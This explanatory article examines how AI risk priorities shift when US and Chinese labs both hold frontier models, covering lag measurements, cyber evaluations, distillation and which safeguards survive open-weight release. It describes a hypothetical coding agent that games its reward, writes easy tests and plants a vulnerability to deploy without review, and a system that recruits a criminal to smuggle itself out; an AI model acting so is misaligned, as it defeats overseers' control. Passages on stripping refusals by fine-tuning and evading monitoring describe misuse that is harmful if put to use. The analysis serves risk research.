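# How AI risk priorities change when several rival countries have frontier models

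## Misuse, misalignment and structural risk, and what it means to rank them

AI risk prioritisation means deciding which dangers from advanced artificial intelligence deserve the most research, money and political attention. These dangers are mostly catastrophic, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack that shuts down a country's power supply, or AI systems that people can no longer control. Researchers commonly sort them by cause. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. Structural risk comes from how competing actors and institutions respond to AI, rather than from a single malicious user or faulty system.

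Much of the planning for these dangers dates from when a few companies in the United States built the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Planners could assume that one country's leading labs would decide the outcome. Most of the danger would go away if those labs trained their models well and guarded them, and nobody else's care would make up for it if they failed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often frame AI safety as the job of advanced AI organisations and leading states, and calls that framing reasonable. But Chinese developers now publish downloadable models only months behind the best American ones, so the assumption that one country's labs decide the outcome may hold for only some of these dangers.

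### The three kinds, with an example of each

The standard picture of misuse is a hacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes someone who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. (The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.) The system does what its user asks, and the danger comes from how much skill it supplies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this as removing a bottleneck, because one motivated person might manage what used to take a team of experts and a good deal of money.

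Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company writing about its own products, but it fits a world of rival states poorly. If a government lab builds a model to attack power grids and then uses it to do so, the definition doesn't count the attack as misuse, because the developer intended it. The broader definition, which covers any deliberate harmful use regardless of the developer's intent, includes that case, and Grey and Segerie list nation states among the possible culprits.

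For misalignment, Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software, whose developers reward it according to how many of its proposed changes go live. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, so it writes easy tests and cuts corners where reviewers are unlikely to look. Pleased with the results, the developers give it more permissions and less supervision. It then submits a change containing a hidden vulnerability that later lets it put code live with no review at all. No one instructed it to do any of this. The fault lies partly in the reward, which encouraged the wrong behaviour (specification gaming), and partly in the goal the system learned from it, which matched good behaviour in training but no longer did once circumstances changed (goal misgeneralisation). Shah and colleagues were least sure whether training would produce harmful long-term goals in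 this way, and rated the chance anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

Structural risk is harder to picture because it requires no malicious person or misaligned AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use nuclear deterrence as an example. A state deters attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, while it still had them, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the railways of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but on one much-debated reading, their interlocking timetables pushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation.

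Their essay was an early statement of the three-way division. Analysts at the time mostly spoke of misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure as a third perspective. Their "accidents" are a wider class than misalignment, since a self-driving car that misreads the road has an accident without pursuing any aim of its own. Shah and colleagues classify such cases separately, as "mistakes", and expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them. The essay also offers a useful test, which is whether the danger would mostly disappear if one person or one engineer had behaved differently. If it would, misuse or accident describes it well enough. If the danger would stay about the same, the cause is structural, and one should ask what conditions made the harm likely instead of what triggered it.

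Google DeepMind's paper applies nearly the same test and then sets structural risk aside. Shah and colleagues explain that each structural risk tends to need a bespoke approach, and often new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply. The paper covers technical work and leaves out governance, which they call "equally if not more important". It is reasonable for a company to concentrate on misuse and misalignment because a lab can do something about them, but that choice tells us very little about how large structural risk is. The category is also broad. Their examples range from AI companions that crowd out real friendships to a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, and it would be odd to give all of them a single place in a ranking.

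### Where the kinds overlap

In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Competition was therefore a large part of the cause of what looks like an accident.

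Competition can also lead to misalignment. A lab that expects a rival to release first has less time to find out what its model has learned, and Grey and Segerie list rushed deployment among the ways competitive pressure makes misalignment worse. Theft also links the categories, because a careful lab's well-behaved model may be stolen and misused. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle it out of the lab. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

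Work on one danger can also make another worse. A model that does what people want will do so for malicious people too, unless something prevents it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right, any assessment of alignment research should also count any misuse risk it adds.

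So it probably makes more sense to compare threat models than to rank the three broad categories. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and what could stop it. For example, "An amateur uses a downloaded model to make a pathogen" is a threat model, and one can argue about each step.

### How large a risk is, and how much work on it helps

People often go straight from "misalignment is the biggest risk" to "more people should work on misalignment". There is a missing step. The size of a risk is one quantity, and the good that one more unit of work does is another:

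*value of one more unit of work = size of the risk × share of that risk the unit removes*

Some invented numbers show how the size of a risk can differ from the value of working on it. Suppose misalignment has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has a 2 per cent chance. Suppose also that another hundred researcher-years would remove a thousandth of the misalignment risk, because the problem is hard, or a hundredth of the misuse risk, because some cheap defences haven't been built yet. The misalignment work would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and the misuse work by 0.02, so the misuse work would be worth twice as much even though misalignment is five times as large a risk.

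The share removed depends on how hard the problem is and on how many people already work on it, since the hundredth researcher usually adds less than the first. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula for the expected benefit per dollar of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. It resembles the scoring of problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, popularised. The share is still hard to estimate, and it changes as people act on the estimate. If a thousand researchers move to misuse, they will soon build the easiest defences, and the next researcher will do more good elsewhere. The formula can therefore guide where to put the next unit of effort, but it is poorly suited to dividing up a whole budget.

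When more countries have frontier models, the size of a risk and the value of work to reduce it can change in opposite directions. For example, a lab can make its own model harder to misuse by improving safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits. But Shah and colleagues concede that if other developers do not follow, an adversary can simply switch to a less secure system. A rival's unguarded model therefore increases the risk of misuse while making the lab's work on safeguards less valuable. Someone who considered only the size of the risk would want more of that work.

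### Open and closed models

Whether the adversary can switch depends a great deal on who holds the model's weights, the numbers (typically many billions) that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Almost everything the model can do is stored in the weights, and the software that runs them is comparatively simple. In practice, the weights are a large file, which anyone who has it can copy.

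With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights file and outsiders use the model through the developer's service. The developer can screen requests, ban a user, fix a fault overnight or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer no longer sees what users ask. The model initially keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but Shah and colleagues point out that a person with the weights can often strip out safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples.

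After releasing a model's weights, a developer can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but copies already downloaded will still work, and the people most likely to keep an old copy are those who prefer it without the fix. Shah and colleagues therefore treat public release as irreversible. Theft of a closed model's weights has much the same effect on a smaller scale, until the thief publishes them.

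### The least careful actor, the most capable one, or neither

How much should it matter that there are now more labs, in more countries? Economists have a helpful way into this from the study of public goods, which are benefits such as flood protection that everyone in a place enjoys, whoever paid. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate contributions to a public good need not simply add up. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells his main example, a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the least careful resident sets the protection for all. That is the weakest-link pattern. Hirshleifer's other pattern is best shot, where only the greatest effort counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates it with a city that has several walls, of which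 only the highest matters. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* actors, protection is

*min(x₁, …, xₙ)* for weakest link, and *max(x₁, …, xₙ)* for best shot.

AI presents both weakest-link and best-shot problems. An attacker who needs a model without safeguards will look for the least guarded one that is good enough, which is a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak in one country threatens the rest. They suggest that technical breakthroughs, such as methods for proving that a system behaves as specified, are best-shot problems, since everyone could use them once one group had found them. The idea that one country's leading labs decide the outcome is also a best-shot view, in which the most capable actor determines what happens and the others hardly matter.

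In Varian's model, each actor chooses how much effort to make, given the cost of effort and the cost of a failure. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing actor, because the extra effort adds no protection. The actor for whom effort is most expensive therefore sets the level. In the best-shot case, the actor for whom effort is cheapest does all the work and the rest free-ride. If more actors are drawn at random from the same population, the highest cost among them tends to rise and the lowest tends to fall, so weakest-link protection gets worse and best-shot protection gets better. If all the actors are identical, adding more leaves weakest-link protection unchanged, so twenty equally careful labs are no worse than two in this model. Weakest-link protection falls when a newcomer finds safety more expensive, or cares less about it, than anyone already there.

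The island analogy has limits. Brooks objects that a resident can build a dyke around their own land and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. On a square island split between two people, this is wasteful, because it takes five side-lengths of dyke in total where a shared sea wall takes four, but it works. A hospital that patches its software is in a roughly similar position, since patching makes it harder to hack even if a careless lab publishes a model that is good at hacking. It is much less clear how anyone could protect themselves against a pandemic on their own.

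In a best-shot problem, the best single effort protects everyone, including people who contributed nothing. A method for aligning AI systems, however, protects only against the systems whose developers use it, so discovering the method may be a best-shot problem while getting it adopted may be closer to a weakest-link problem.

In a third pattern, the outcome depends on how the actors interact, and neither *min* nor *max* describes it well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". If the adversary's generals think the same, each side will hold back only as long as it trusts the other to do so, and a wrong guess can end restraint on both sides. The two sides may be equally careful and capable,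 and making one of them a little more careful might change nothing.

The kinds of risk do not match the patterns one to one. Structural risk belongs with interaction, more or less by definition, and misuse leans towards weakest link once weights are public. People disagree most about misalignment. If a single misaligned system anywhere could cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the least careful lab. If only the most capable system could get past everyone's defences, including defences that run on other AI systems, the risk depends on the leading labs, and a misaligned model from a following lab (one whose best models trail the frontier by months) is a smaller problem. And if labs release too early because they are watching one another, the risk depends on the rivalry between them. The length of a following lab's lag matters because a model that trails by years would meet far stronger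 systems on the defending side, and a model that trails by a few months might not.

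## How far other countries' models lag behind the leaders

To measure a lag, one takes the score that a following lab's model gets when it comes out, finds the first leading model that scored at least as well, and subtracts the dates:

*lag = date the following model came out − date a leading model first reached that score*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. By this measure, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score that well, which the American company Anthropic released on 1 September.

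The lag then grows by a day every day until a following lab releases something better. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind. The measured gap can depend heavily on the date of the measurement. For about three months after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes people asking whether China's models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap between the best open and best closed models on another Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. A measurement in mid-October would have shown a widening gap that had nearly closed three weeks later.

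The lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot was already selling access to the model through its own service on 23 October. Measured from that date, the lag is 52 days. The earlier date is better for comparing what two countries' labs can build, but the later one is right for assessing misuse, because only then could anyone download the model and strip out its safeguards.

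Raschka's figures compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, and some of the open models are American. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175, compared with 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. In late 2026 the two comparisons give similar results because the best open models are Chinese. Ergo, the strongest American open model, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. Some Chinese companies keep the weights of their best models private, but those models don't seem to be much better than the open ones. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored about the same as Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day in April.

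### Why the estimates run from two months to ten

Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag every day, including during weeks when no new open model appeared, so its method should give a longer lag than Raschka's.

Epoch AI's rule for "caught up", by contrast, makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and every score on it is an estimate with some error. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher,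 the average lag for the same models and test results rose from four months to six.

The larger disagreement is about which tests to trust. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months, which matches Raschka's 130 days. The recent lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up.

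The lag probably looks shorter on public tests because their questions end up in training data and developers tune their models to do well on famous tests. Closed labs do this too, but a following lab with fewer customers has more to gain from a good headline score. Private tests may somewhat overstate the lag, though. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which could have inflated the closed models' results. The post suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the gap on real work is wider still, since the big closed labs see far more of how customers use their models.

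CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, found the same split within one model. According to DeepSeek's own chosen benchmarks, its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about level with American models from two months before. CAISI put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

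*pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)*

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts models on one scale, from which CAISI reads off the lag.

The eight-month estimate combines very uneven results. On one olympiad-style mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent, against 100 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and 92 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so it might be suspected of picking tests that favour its own side. CAISI says it committed to the set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which partly answers that worry. When the frontier moves quickly,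 eight months is a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

Other countries' models seem to have lagged the leaders in general capability by between four and eight months for most of 2026, though the lower estimate relies on tests that developers can prepare for. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag of 64 days, but that figure reflects one model at its most favorable point.

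It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. According to the LessWrong post, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average was three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. Catching up has happened in bursts before. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the French model Mixtral seemed to be closing in on GPT-4 at the end of 2023, OpenAI then pulled ahead with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 matched those models in December 2024. Extrapolating from such bursts is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated the closing gap and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

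### The UK institute's cyber study

A model's general lag is a poor guide to any one danger, since the model can be nearly level at mathematics and far behind at something else. The best-documented case is hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first public estimate of the lag in that ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and found them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI cares about the lag because it is how long defenders have to prepare.

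The first of the study's two parts was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were suited to a technical person with little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 to an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

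The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 had, which put it nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

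As AISI says, this is weaker evidence than the narrow tasks provide, because there were far fewer simulated networks than tasks. A stalled attempt also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long job. Still, a longer lag on long jobs fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell furthest behind on some of the reasoning and agent tests.

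The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full 100-million-token run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use each developer's advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. Even so, an attacker who can make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus may accept a somewhat weaker model.

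AISI lists several limits. The simulated networks have no defenders watching them, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not mean success against a well-run company. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The results cover only hacking. The estimate of 4 to 7 months uses closed models released no later than February 2026. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest gains AISI had seen, and AISI could not say whether open models would repeat them.

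How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the skill tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the top American models at building web interfaces in tests run by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best models at cyberattacks. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment also included 41 tasks based on known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

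The jump spread within months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model was strong at building complete attacks, as Mythos Preview had been five months before. Anthropic has a stake in how people see a rival's models, but Barry at Epoch AI got a similar result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new and better-protected networks, Moonshot's latest model did about as well as one Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held". Although the lag in months had stayed much the same, the hacking ability available for download had risen a great deal.

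### What keeps the followers close, and what holds them back

The most disputed explanation for the catch-up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than producing good answers another way, but it may also pass on some of the stronger model's unwanted traits.

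On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports their view that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique,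 according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but object to companies using it to extract restricted capabilities from American models. The labs had made similar complaints in February, when Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

The Chinese side rejects the charge of distillation. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese Embassy called it baseless, according to Particle News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation to copy US AI models*. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's large improvement to its own changes in architecture, including a new training optimiser and a way for the model to handle long texts with less computation. 佘 says Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American labs had tightened their defences against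 distillation, and calls this the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models' progress comes only from copying.

This is a fair counterexample to the claim that distillation explains everything, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that distillation helps a lot. The labs' new defences may not block all distillation, and answers collected before they were in place are still good training data. A lab can also invent a more efficient architecture and still train on answers from another lab's model. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's progress in a remark quoted by Just Security, and the public evidence supports little more than that. Someone would have to retrain the same model without the distilled data to measure how much distillation contributed, and only the companies could do that.

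In July, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that Kimi K3's weak hacking results supported the distillation allegations. But the results could also have been weak because the lab had concentrated on coding and chat, and the evidence for distillation looks weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5.

How long the lag can last depends partly on how much followers rely on distillation. A follower that depends on it has to wait for the leader's model to go on sale, collect its answers, and then train on them, so it can stay close but can't get ahead. 佘 grants this logic. Such dependence would also give the leaders some control over the lag, because they could detect and block the copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made roughly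 that argument in the April memo when he suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last. Leaders could also keep their best models off the market. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but an open model had similar abilities five months later. That isn't a clean test of withholding models, because GPT-5.5, which had made a comparable jump, was on general sale from April.

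Research papers and open-weight models also spare a lagging lab many failed experiments by showing which methods worked. Even a brief announcement helps. When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it described the method only in outline, but other labs still learned that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the money.

The followers are furthest behind in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which must account for some of that difference, though American companies also had more money to spend.

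So far the chip shortage seems to have delayed Chinese labs without stopping them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. CAISI rated the two models about equal. If the estimates are roughly right, a follower can reproduce last year's frontier with a fraction of the computation, and chip controls alone won't keep an ability out of its reach for long. But the leaders can apply the same savings to far more chips, and they have more computing power left over for experiments and for serving customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that one way closed labs could pull ahead of open models is to use feedback from their users directly in training. The post treats the long-run gap as mainly economic, because revenue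 pays for the next round of investment.

### Models that nobody outside the lab has seen

All these estimates compare models that people outside the lab can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. For example, if an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes and releases an equal one in August, the public lag is four months but the true lag is seven.

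Chinese labs have unreleased models, as the leading labs do, so the gap between released models (the public lag) differs from the gap between each side's best models (the true lag) if one side waits longer to release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of putting it on sale, and a lab that wants attention for catching up has reason to release quickly. The public lag therefore probably understates the true lag, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. The public lag matters for most misuse, because criminals can only use models that are available. But a government deciding whether its rival is about to pull ahead needs to know the true lag, and each side has to guess what the other hasn't released.

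### Mostly two countries

The rival countries with frontier models are mostly the United States and China. Every model that Raschka, AISI and CAISI place at or near the frontier comes from an American or a Chinese company. None of the lag studies gives a separate figure for France, South Korea or the Gulf states, though all of them have companies or institutes that train their own models. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral published in April 2024, scored 121 on Epoch AI's index, below the 126 of the GPT-4 version that OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, scored 104 in 2023. Those results are too old to show where either country stands in late 2026. Computing power is a more current guide, and all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18 per cent of it.

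The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all released leading open-weight models during 2026, and they compete with one another as well as with American developers. Far more countries can use a near-frontier model than can build one. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model about as good as China's best public one, but it still depends on Moonshot or another developer for its next model.

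## Misuse when capable model weights can be downloaded

A criminal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as a government can, and Moonshot will probably never learn who downloaded it or what they do with it. How much this adds to misuse depends on which of a developer's safeguards still work when people run the model on their own machines, and how much these models help attackers in practice.

### Which safeguards survive release

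Trained refusals are the only common safeguard that comes with the weights. They are easy to remove by fine-tuning because refusal training mostly changes which requests a model will answer and leaves its knowledge and skills in place. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

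Filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. A developer can publish its filters too, and a careful company may well install them, but an attacker will leave them out.

Monitoring works because the developer sees many requests together. Hundreds of requests from one account to check different banks' servers for weaknesses look suspicious, even if each would look innocent alone. Travis Lanham, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that an attacker who runs the model locally can "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

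Account bans and identity checks fail for a similar reason, since an attacker who has the file needs no account. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their best models for hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, but a developer cannot require this for a file that anyone can copy. Withdrawing a faulty model does not remove the copies people already have. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but even a stricter licence would hardly deter someone planning a serious crime.

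Many people who use open-weight models never download them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so it is easier to pay a company that already runs it. That company can filter requests, monitor use and ban customers, just as the original developer could. But any number of companies can run the same file, and a customer banned by one can go to another, so protection depends on the least careful host. A criminal group with some money can also rent hardware and run the model itself.

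Saxe thinks privacy matters more to criminals than having the best model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so an assistant that helps with many tasks could change it a great deal. One person could direct a team of hacking agents to break into a network and spread across it, with no provider watching. On this view, an open model somewhat worse than the frontier could still help criminals more than a better model whose provider reports its users.

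### GLM-5.3, from announcement to release

Z.ai had published the previous model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called its safeguards "mixed". A GuidePoint Security consultant told Axios that, soon after the release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the model's refusals.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos 5, which is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen (Reuters) report the scores Z.ai published. CyberGym tests whether a model can read code, find a security flaw and confirm that it is real. ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome tasks that British and American testers had given Kimi K3, tests whether it can then build a working attack that uses the flaw (an exploit).

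| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was clearly behind at turning them into attacks. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. The jump in hacking ability therefore came from the later stages of training, which cost much less than building a new base model.

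Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that Wagner knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners first. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and promised a "trusted access" programme that would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users.

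The programme resembled the American labs' access limits, except that Z.ai also intended to publish the weights. Verification can control who uses Z.ai's own service, but not who runs a downloaded copy. Z.ai conceded in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks of testing.

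On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model most capable at hacking so far. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then tested its refusals and found that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, so independent confirmation would be useful.

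In October, the security firm Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out dependent steps, and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of the attacks. It completed three at least once, moving between machines and writing its own tools to extract the target data. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The model may have refused nothing partly because it could reasonably treat a simulated network as authorised testing, but an attacker can also claim to be doing authorised testing.

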